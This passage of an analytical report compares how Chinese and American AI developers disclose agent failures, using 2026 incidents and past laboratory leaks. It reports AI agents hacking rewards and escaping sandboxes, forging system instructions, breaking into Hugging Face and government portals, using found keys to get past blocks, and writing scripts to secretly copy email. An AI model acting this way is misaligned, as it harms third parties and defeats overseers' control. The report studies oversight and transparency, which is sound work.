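Several Chinese companies described related behaviour in their 2026 technical papers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed these papers in his newsletter article *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and found that all the developers were struggling with reward hacking. An agent in training earns a score for its results, and reward hacking means raising the score in a way the developers did not intend. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, but the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets for points, and never finished the race.

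An agent taking a test can raise its score by looking up the answers. To prevent this, developers run tests in a sandbox, an environment with little or no access to other computers. The table lists what each company has described, according to Colville.

| Company | What it has described |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its model reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by other routes after the sandbox had denied it access. It tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. |
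| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used network access that their sandboxes already allowed to look for answers outside the test. |
| Moonshot | In early testing, its model Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training. |
| Alibaba | Its model Qwen3.8 tried to leave the sandbox to find answers, as did models from other companies. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. |
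| MiniMax | Its models hacked their rewards in mathematical proofs and in training for realistic chatbots. The company has published nothing on whether they tried to leave a sandbox. |

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's accounts describe internal AI failures, because the agents damaged the companies' own systems. The other accounts describe events closer to near misses. None of the papers reports that an agent broke through a properly configured sandbox or harmed anyone else's computers, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has shown an agent doing either.

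The papers are useful evidence because the developers had something to lose by publishing them. They are poor evidence of how often failures happen, since each company chose what to include. Colville points out that Moonshot wrote about its difficulties in controlling Kimi K3 but left out the model's tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers. A developer usually publishes such a paper when it releases a model, so how soon it discloses a failure depends on the release schedule. If the company cancels the model, it may never publish a paper.

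### The agents on Tencent's servers

Outsiders disclosed the Chinese incident with the best-documented timeline. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents on servers belonging to Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat, repeatedly tried to get harmless facts from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, such as which entrance zoo visitors normally use. When Amap blocked their requests, some tried other methods, including using access keys they had found in public code.

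Swarmchasers, a group of AI-safety researchers, counted 2,818 attempts. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, most of the attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had got past Amap's main defences. Some of the requests went through public web services, which may be how people outside both companies could follow them.

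| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 September | First recorded attempt |
| 4 October | Swarmchasers publishes an initial account |
| 5 October | The news site TechCrunch reports it |
| 8 October | Last recorded attempt |
| 14 October | Swarmchasers publishes its full report |
| 16 October | Tencent acknowledges the behaviour |
| 18 October | A Beijing newspaper reports Tencent's reply |

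The public therefore heard from outsiders after six days and from Tencent after 18. It is less certain when Tencent recognised the problem. The full report quoted someone familiar with Tencent's work, who said the agents came from a Tencent team's evaluation of other companies' models. At least one person there therefore knew by 14 October, so Tencent took at least two days to disclose the problem. If Tencent learned of it from the first account, the delay was 12 days. The agents' activity ended four days after that account, either because Tencent stopped them or because the evaluation finished, but it is unclear which.

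The researchers also interfered with the agents they were observing. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* (2026) describes how they hid text on a web page inviting the agents to send them questions, and answered the messages that arrived from 7 October. By then some agents had apparently come across the investigation. The agents' behaviour in the last two days is therefore weaker evidence of what they would have done on their own, but most of the activity came earlier. The researchers traced all 17 message inboxes they inspected to Tencent's servers in Hong Kong, but could not determine which models were running there.

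Tencent confirmed that the agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. It denied that they were its Hunyuan models and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The researchers also saw little sign of coordination, so they preferred the word "fleet" to "swarm", according to Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026). Alibaba, whose service the agents had targeted, declined to comment.

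Tencent replied on X, an American platform that China blocks. A reporter for the newspaper Beijing News (新京报) saw the statement there on 17 October, and the newspaper's article, *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (2026), summarised both the reply and the foreign researchers' findings. So Chinese readers could learn about the incident from a domestic source within days. But Tencent seems to have addressed a foreign audience first, which makes sense if it was more worried about its reputation abroad.

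The Indian Express says the Tencent case is apparently the first known incident of rogue agents that a major Chinese company has acknowledged. That is true only if the ROME report is excluded because researchers, rather than Alibaba's management, published it. The Tencent case falls just outside the definition of an internal AI failure because another company built the models, but Tencent ran the test and was responsible for containing the agents.

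### What outsiders can test for themselves

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the internal settings that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and look for problems the developer has not mentioned.

The American security firm Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported on 7 August that the model had escaped from a test environment developed by the British government. "Escaped" is probably too strong, because Colville explains that the sandbox was misconfigured and allowed access to a list of websites, including GitHub, and that Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, add that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. The test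 showed that the model would leave the sandbox if it found a way out, which is similar to what Xiaomi and Z.ai had reported about their own agents.

A later test shows how easily outsiders can misread such behaviour. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a short piece of text to a server in Beijing, which its task did not require. The sandbox blocked the attempt. Although this looked like a possible attempt to pass users' data to China, other researchers suggested that the model had learned to save files on Alibaba's servers, probably because Alibaba had trained it on thousands of exercises that stored files there. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* also relays the criticism that Cohere, a potential rival, had steered the model towards this behaviour without measuring how often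 it occurred unprompted. Two weeks later, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reported follow-up research that found the behaviour was likely accidental.

Tests like these can reveal what a released model tends to do, but not what happened while the company was training it. The batch checks at the Lanzhou vaccine plant had a similar limit. Alibaba has also released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, according to Ding and Anderson, so outsiders can no longer download the full version and examine it on their own computers.

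### The American incidents of 2026

The best-known American case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the agents as looking for the test's answers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, which lasted until 13 July.

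According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and concluded the next day that its agents had probably been responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before that conclusion, on 16 July. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to detect it, while Hugging Face took at most five.

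The full story came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report, 37 days after it had linked the attack to its agents. METR, which had investigated from outside the company, released its own findings the same day. In Beijing in 2004, by contrast, WHO was still waiting for some of the details when the ministry published its findings.

Anthropic disclosed its own failures before any victim is known to have done so. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was therefore between 91 and 120 days old. The length of the disclosure delay depends on when Anthropic noticed the breaches. Its announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so it may have found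 them only when it reviewed old tests. If its engineers had known since April, the disclosure delay was nearly as long as the time since the earliest breach.

In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May, at least 93 days earlier. Companies usually confirm what someone else has already raised, so Google may not have been the first to disclose it.

Governments have also been affected. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). An agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. That period ends at the internal report, not at public disclosure. It includes both the time before anyone noticed the access and any time the developer spent deciding whether to report it.

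On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier that had harmed nobody. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected that its training against manipulation by outsiders might have caused the behaviour, but was uncertain. Because no email left the company, nobody outside would have found out about the incident if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

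| Incident | Began | Public account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| Agents on Tencent's servers | 28 September 2026 | Outside researchers, 4 October | 6 days |
| OpenAI's email scripts | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI, 18 November | A few weeks |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| Google's test | May 2026 | Google's confirmation, September | 93 to 152 days |
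| Alibaba's ROME | Undated | Researchers' technical report, December 2025 | Unknown |

Outsiders gave the two fastest accounts, one of which concerned a Chinese company. When the developer spoke first, the public waited weeks or months. This is partly inevitable, because a company can speak first only if nobody outside has already noticed. But it suggests that the delay depends heavily on whether the agent leaves traces on someone else's computers and whether their owner is willing to talk, as Hugging Face was and Alibaba was not.

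The correction delay is hard to measure in these cases because few have a count of people harmed. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This raised the total, but outsiders don't know when Anthropic discovered the incident, so they can't tell whether it had withheld the higher count.

### What developers promise to disclose

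The American companies made most of these disclosures even though no comprehensive federal law required them to inform the public. Colville stresses this because it means the difference between the two countries does not come mainly from legal duties to the public. American developers have made a habit of publishing such reports, at least since the summer of 2026, but they could stop.

Colville finds that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy, which would tell employees how to raise a concern and protect them when they do. Reporters in the Lanzhou case relied on insiders, which suggests that such policies matter. Without one, an engineer who sees an AI agent break into another company's server may only be able to tell a manager who would prefer not to report it.

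Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said that it included only those that were already public. The company later removed the list from its website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Colville takes this as a sign that such channels for disclosure depend on the government's permission. The evidence fits his reading, but there are also good security reasons to keep lists of vulnerabilities off a company's website. The list also covered flaws in other people's software, rather than failures of Z.ai's model.

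Other Chinese promises are about preventing incidents. After the Amap incident, Tencent said it was tightening network access and monitoring its agents more closely, and in the same week ByteDance announced a new unit for model and agent safety. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models. Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. These measures may make incidents less likely, but they don't commit any company to announcing an incident if one happens.

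Fear could explain some of this reluctance. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese developers were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already weak abroad (Khaleej Times). They have grounds for this fear. DeepSeek had been more open about its agents' misbehaviour than most of its Chinese competitors, yet in October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove its products from their systems. There is no sign that DeepSeek's paper led to the order, but another company's lawyers could still conclude that DeepSeek had gained no trust by being open.

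Developers might prefer to share information privately. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) calls for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information. Developers could then learn from each other's failures without first agreeing on what to tell the public. As with internal reports, outsiders would not see what was shared.

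### Why so few Chinese cases are known

China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites. Most are probably not capable agents, but the incidents described here are still few for an industry of that size. Chinese companies may have had few failures, or they may have had more that they did not notice or did not disclose.

Some people in the Chinese industry favour the first explanation, saying their models are not yet sophisticated enough to go rogue in an alarming way (Khaleej Times). This is plausible for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which required considerable skill, but less so for smaller failures. ROME was far from the frontier and still opened a connection to an outside computer, and the technical papers show that more capable Chinese agents hack their rewards much as American ones do. Chan thinks Chinese models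 can already "cause some real trouble".

Poor detection probably accounts for some of the gap. The ROME team did not know what its agent was doing until the firewall raised an alarm, and Tencent's promise of closer monitoring suggests its earlier monitoring was inadequate. But American companies missed failures too. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company.

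Silence about known failures is the hardest explanation to test, but the American record suggests that it can make companies look much safer than they are. By 1 July 2026, Anthropic's models had broken into at least one organisation, the incident in Google's test had happened, and an agent had got into the Medicare portal, but no developer had announced any of these.

Hugging Face made its announcement two weeks later, and most of the American disclosures followed within ten weeks. No Chinese company has yet announced that another company's agents broke into its systems. Alibaba had the best opportunity to do so in October, when it declined to comment on the agents at Amap.

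## What the laboratory record predicts for Chinese AI companies

The expectation that Chinese AI companies would disclose their failures late rests on four premises:

1. Leaks came to light late, and outsiders often noticed them first.
2. The institutions responsible had reasons to stay silent.
3. Officials decided what to tell the public.
4. Chinese AI companies work under the same conditions.

If all four premises are true, an internal failure at a Chinese AI company is likely to become public late and only in part. The first three concern laboratories and vaccine plants, and the Chinese cases support them to different degrees. The fourth extends the argument to AI and has the least evidence.

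### Testing the premises

The first premise holds up well. Hospitals recognised SARS in Beijing 27 days after the student fell ill, and people at a neighbouring institute were the first to test positive after the Lanzhou leak. Chongqing is an exception because the company's own health checks found the antibodies, although it had been collecting positive tests for years. But the record exaggerates the role of outsiders because it omits any leak that a laboratory notices and keeps secret.

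The second premise is almost certainly true, since any organisation that has an accident has reasons to keep quiet. But those reasons can delay disclosure only once somebody there knows about the accident. The virology institute in Beijing probably did not know that its staff had SARS, so its motives can't explain the four weeks before the hospital's test. Motives matter much more for the university in Harbin, which said nothing for nearly six months after the first positive test. Likewise, an AI company's motives should lengthen the delay only after its engineers have understood what their agent did.

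Officials made most of the announcements, as the third premise states, but the announcements were not always slow. In April 2004 the health ministry told the public about SARS within a day of the positive test. Journalists at *Caijing* in 2004, *China Youth Daily* in 2011 and Caixin in 2020 also got around official control. The premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the timing of disclosure depends on what officials stand to gain or lose.

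AI companies do share some of these conditions. They report serious incidents to officials rather than to the public, and they decide for themselves how serious an incident is. Bandurski writes that the economic goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety concerns. He cites a State Council target for AI to reach 70 per cent of China's society and economy within two years. A provincial official with a target like that has little reason to publicise a local company's accident.

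In the few known AI cases, however, officials have played a smaller part than they did after the leaks. ROME's developers described its behaviour themselves, and outside researchers and then Tencent described the agents on Tencent's servers. There is no known official account of either incident. On 16 October 2026, the day Tencent replied, premier Li Qiang chaired a cabinet meeting that discussed AI. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* reports that the meeting called for better risk assessment and for holding the "bottom line" on AI safety, which could apply to any company. Officials may have thought the Tencent incident too small to comment on. If an agent hurt people, they might take over the announcements, as they did in Lanzhou.

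The evidence that disclosure would be partial is stronger than the evidence that it would be late. The first official accounts left out two of the eleven people infected in Beijing and nearly all the residents affected in Lanzhou. In its reply, as The Indian Express reports it, Tencent did not name the models behind the agents or say when it noticed the problem.

Late and partial disclosure is common outside China too. Texas A&M took about a year to report a *Brucella* infection, and American AI companies have taken months to announce some break-ins by their agents. The laboratory record is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese companies will disclose failures more slowly than American ones. The better reason to expect this is that outsiders have fewer ways to force a Chinese company to release information.

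### From Chernobyl to AI

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, makes a much broader argument from China's accidents. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They start from Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused the accident and an authoritarian government's response made it worse. They conclude that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China.

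Drexel and Kelley write that officials suppress bad news because they could lose their positions for reporting it, so a small accident grows. The public never learns enough to demand reform, a condition Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia", and companies keep taking risks. Their examples include the sale of HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s and the SARS cover-up of 2003. They also cite the weeks between the first recorded COVID-19 case in December 2019 and 20 January 2020, when China acknowledged that the virus spread between people. By then seven million people had left Wuhan.

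The laboratory record bears only on the claim that the Chinese government will handle AI accidents worse, not on the claim that Chinese companies will have more of them. For the claim about companies, Drexel and Kelley point to attitudes. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attribute Chinese optimism to the suppression of past disasters, but they also mention that China escaped poverty during decades of rapid technological progress. That alone could make people optimistic about technology.

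Their examples are all disasters that officials handled badly. They omit the 2004 Beijing outbreak, which the ministry announced quickly only a year after the SARS cover-up. They also omit Lanzhou, which would have helped their case. They predicted that tighter control of the media under Xi Jinping had made public exposure even less likely. Caixin's article on Lanzhou doesn't refute this, but it shows that exposure was still possible in 2020.

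Drexel and Kelley conceded that an AI disaster could happen anywhere and that the United States, as the leader in the technology, ran a high risk of damaging failures. Later events support this point, since American companies' agents carried out the most serious publicly known break-ins of 2026. Drexel and Kelley also argued that China could have dangerous accidents even if it was far behind, because advanced models are easy to steal, copy or adapt.

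The gap has since narrowed enough to weaken the objection. According to Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. If failures depend mainly on capability, Chinese developers should start having incidents like July's attack on Hugging Face between October 2026 and January 2027. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, also thought that Chinese developers might need to advance further before encountering such cases. But the three-to-six-month estimate comes from one anonymous diplomat, and an agent's chance of escaping also depends on how carefully a company sets up its tests.

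Drexel has repeated and extended the argument. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, warns of an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China, partly because of censorship of accident information. Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) names China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" as probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk. He recommends that the United States extend its lead over China as far as it can and put less emphasis on risk when it promotes its AI abroad.

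Critics object to this use of the rivalry with China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use the pretence of an arms race to discard safety thresholds dating from the nuclear age, and cites Drexel and Kelley among the writers who justify this. The criticism fits Drexel's later report better than the 2023 article, which urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work. Because the objection is to the policy, it could be right even if Chinese companies do hide their failures.

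### Regulation and safety research in China

In 2023 Drexel and Kelley dismissed much of China's AI legislation as a way to keep companies obedient and competitive, and to suppress information that threatened the regime. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel told Joe Webster that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral".

That description is now out of date. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles some of the scientists most vocal about safety, including Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed AI laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, although it remained linked to geopolitical competition. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that laboratories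 and researchers, as well as policymakers, were contributing to "substantial progress".

Official guidance has changed as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework as a significant evolution, with new material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a system for grading risks. The third version came out on 14 September 2026. Reuters reports that its list of risks includes agents that deceive evaluators, conceal what they can do or exploit weaknesses in isolated test environments. The inclusion of these risks suggests that the government is concerned about more than censorship.

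But none of this work obliges a company to tell the public about a failure. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) article describes CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, as more of a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. It is not a regulator that could require a company to explain a failure. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) deals with catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage, far more than any known failure of an AI agent has caused.

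Better safety work should make failures rarer and help engineers notice them sooner, but it has much less effect on whether and when the public is told. China tightened its laboratory rules after 2004, yet the residents of Lanzhou still waited months for a count of infections. Chinese regulation can therefore be good even where failures are kept secret.

Chinese officials have called for prompt disclosure in at least one case, but the company at fault was American. On 17 September 2026 the Ministry of State Security published an article about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages on it. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks* reports the ministry's complaint that the companies involved had noticed the activity within weeks but had not issued a specific public warning, and that similar activity had then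 appeared on another platform. The ministry also wanted records of such incidents preserved. Heilongjiang's health officials were similarly open in 2019 about infections that had come from another province. An equally frank article about a Chinese company would be much stronger evidence of commitment to openness. Still, a Chinese engineer or journalist who wants an incident published can now quote the ministry.

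Other countries have also neglected incident reporting. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six. The report, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, also acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell from a company's own statements whether its safeguards are fully in place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out China and the United States, found no provision for reporting serious incidents in 78 of its 105 records on the subject. The lack of a dedicated Chinese rule is therefore fairly ordinary and can't by itself show that China is unusually secretive.

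### Where an AI failure differs from a leak

A leak can send people to hospital, but a computer that an AI agent has entered may keep working normally, and its owner may never check it. If the agent damages only its developer's own systems, nobody outside the company has any evidence. Late disclosure, or none, is therefore considerably more likely than after a leak. This difference matters less when the agent breaks something people use every day, such as a payment system.

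Computers do keep logs, which are automatic records of what a program did and when. ROME's developers used them to trace the firewall's alerts to the agent, and logs should generally shorten the detection delay. Their effect on disclosure depends on who has them. A company can withhold its logs or delete them after a few weeks, but a manager who wants to deny an incident has to consider that the victim or a cloud provider may have a copy.

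Whether a company is publicly listed makes less difference to disclosure than one might expect. Some developers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are part of listed groups, and others are private. The owner of the Lanzhou plant was also listed, but it told investors about the leak only after officials had named the plant. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the share of large American companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, but describes public disclosure of AI risks as limited. A general warning that AI could cause harm does not disclose harm that has already occurred. Duties to disclose specific information seem to work better. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

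Chinese AI developers can disclose failures in technical papers, an outlet that a vaccine plant lacks. Because developers decide when to publish and what to include, they are more likely to disclose a failure late and in part than not at all. Published model weights help less, because outsiders can't use them to detect an accident during training.

Foreign witnesses do the most to raise the chance of disclosure. As an invented example, suppose that each party that knows about a failure has an independent 20 per cent chance of making it public. If only the company knows, the chance of disclosure is 20 per cent. If five parties know, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of disclosure is about 67 per cent.

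This calculation assumes that the five decide independently. Five Chinese companies under one regulator might all stay silent for the same reason, while a bank in Germany would decide for itself, so one foreign witness adds more to the chance of disclosure than another Chinese one. Foreign victims don't always disclose attacks, though. Thorbecke reports in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that Hugging Face's chief executive sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents.

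AI's strategic value is a reason to keep failures secret from the public, though not necessarily from the government. Frontier models are central to China's rivalry with the United States, whereas livestock vaccines mattered little to it. On the day of Tencent's reply, the government proposed export controls on advanced AI, and according to Thorbecke the official explanation cited the risk of AI escaping human control. Officials who see this as a security risk will want to hear about failures quickly, but they may treat the reports as secret. Secrecy rules stopped doctors from writing about SARS in early 2003. Chinese researchers and state media have argued that slowing the development of advanced models could help American companies keep their lead. A serious accident in China would be awkward for them because it would strengthen the case for slowing down.

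Employees could make up for some of this secrecy, but they would take a risk. Kelley told Webster that whistleblowers in China had essentially no protection. The infectious disease law now protects people who report an outbreak in good faith, but it doesn't protect an engineer who reports an AI agent.

### Four predictions

The answers in the table are inferred from a small number of laboratory and AI cases. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely the "Speaks first" answer is to be right. We can't predict a number of days from the laboratory leaks, because an AI agent can do in an hour what takes a pathogen weeks.

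| | Contained in the company | Harm to people or firms in China | Intrusion into a foreign system | Failure that keeps spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices first | The company's engineers or its cloud provider | The victims or their customers | The system's owner or independent researchers | Cloud providers and security firms in several countries |
| Speaks first | The developers, in a technical paper, or nobody | Victims, customers or journalists | The owner or independent researchers | Security firms or a foreign government |
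| Longest delay | Disclosure | Correction | Detection | Correction |
| First account | Accurate about the behaviour, vague about dates and damage | Right that something failed, unreliable about the cause and the number harmed | Good on technical traces, weak on which model was responsible and why | Unreliable about the origin and the scale |
| Confidence | High (85%) | Moderate (60%) | Fairly high (75%) | Low (55%) |

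Most failures contained within a company will probably never become public, because nobody outside has evidence, no rule requires an announcement, and the harm is to the company's own equipment. In a case of human sabotage, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model and informed his university and industry bodies. It confirmed the matter publicly in October, after claims about it had spread on social media, and disputed the reported damage of more than $10 million, according to Liberal.gr's *TikTok*. Without the rumours, the company might never have disclosed the case publicly.

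Continued silence can't confirm this prediction, because the public would also hear nothing if there had been no failures. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, "We don't know if there have been any AI incidents in China similar" to the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator could provide better evidence by publishing how many incidents companies reported each year. A total close to the number companies had announced publicly would count against the prediction. So would a series of dated reports by Chinese developers, published within weeks of failures that had harmed nobody.

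**Harm to people or firms in China.** Officials will probably speak sooner if they need the public's help, as they did with SARS in 2004 but not in Lanzhou. If an agent exposed bank passwords, they would therefore probably issue a prompt warning, because customers would have to change their passwords. If an agent deleted a supplier's records, the only result might be a private settlement, particularly if the supplier depended on the developer for its computing. Even a company as large as Alibaba kept quiet about the agents on Tencent's servers.

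Victims may also notice harm long before they connect it with AI. One of Anthropic's agents sent American police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and an officer reading such a tip has no obvious reason to suspect that an AI wrote it. Once officials know the cause, the number of people harmed is likely to be the last fact to come out, as it was in Lanzhou.

This prediction would look wrong if officials published new counts within days of receiving them, or if a developer announced harm that its victims had not yet noticed. Confidence in it is only moderate because there is no well-documented case of an AI agent seriously harming people or firms in China to compare it with.

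An intrusion into a foreign system should take the longest to detect, since a skilled agent may leave no obvious damage and the foreign owner may need weeks to notice the intrusion. Disclosure should then follow fairly quickly, because neither the owner nor independent researchers need permission from Chinese officials to disclose it. The Tencent case supports this only in part, because an outside group, Swarmchasers, found the agents, but the agents' target was Chinese. Swarmchasers told Thorbecke that there were probably "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet".

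The developer would probably reply within days or a few weeks of a credible public account, and deny whatever it could. The foreign account would also need checking, because a company that finds a Chinese AI agent on its servers may assume espionage, and a commercial rival may have reason to exaggerate. Rowan Howard-Jones of Swarmchasers has suggested that companies agree on which facts to publish after every incident, which would make the two sides' accounts easier to compare.

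If a foreign government found the agent, it might keep the intrusion secret or raise it privately with Beijing, which the new incident channel between China and the United States could make easier. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a Chinese company announcing its agent's break-in before the victim knew about it, as Anthropic appears to have done in July 2026.

**A failure that keeps spreading** would be an agent that copied itself to new computers faster than people could shut it down. No Chinese case is known. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry, and found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. The laboratory leaks are a poor guide to this kind of failure, because the 2004 outbreak ended within weeks and brucellosis hardly ever spreads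 between people. The natural SARS epidemic of 2003 and the start of COVID-19 are closer, and in both, officials withheld important information for weeks or months. They would have less time to withhold information about an agent that reached foreign computers within minutes.

The agent's existence would therefore become public quickly, but its origin might not. Anyone can download a Chinese model with published weights, so an agent running on one could have escaped from a company in Hangzhou or from a student's computer in Ohio. Early accounts of its origin would probably be wrong at least some of the time. The number of affected computers in China could take even longer to come out, since the authorities would have the best count and might withhold it. Countries have few procedures for exchanging such figures. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for sharing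 risk information internationally and holding joint exercises in only seven of its 24 countries.

The prediction would be wrong if Chinese officials announced such a failure first and then published a new count of affected systems every few days. It would also be wrong if the agent spread abroad for months without anyone making it public, which would show that foreign witnesses matter much less than assumed in the other predictions.
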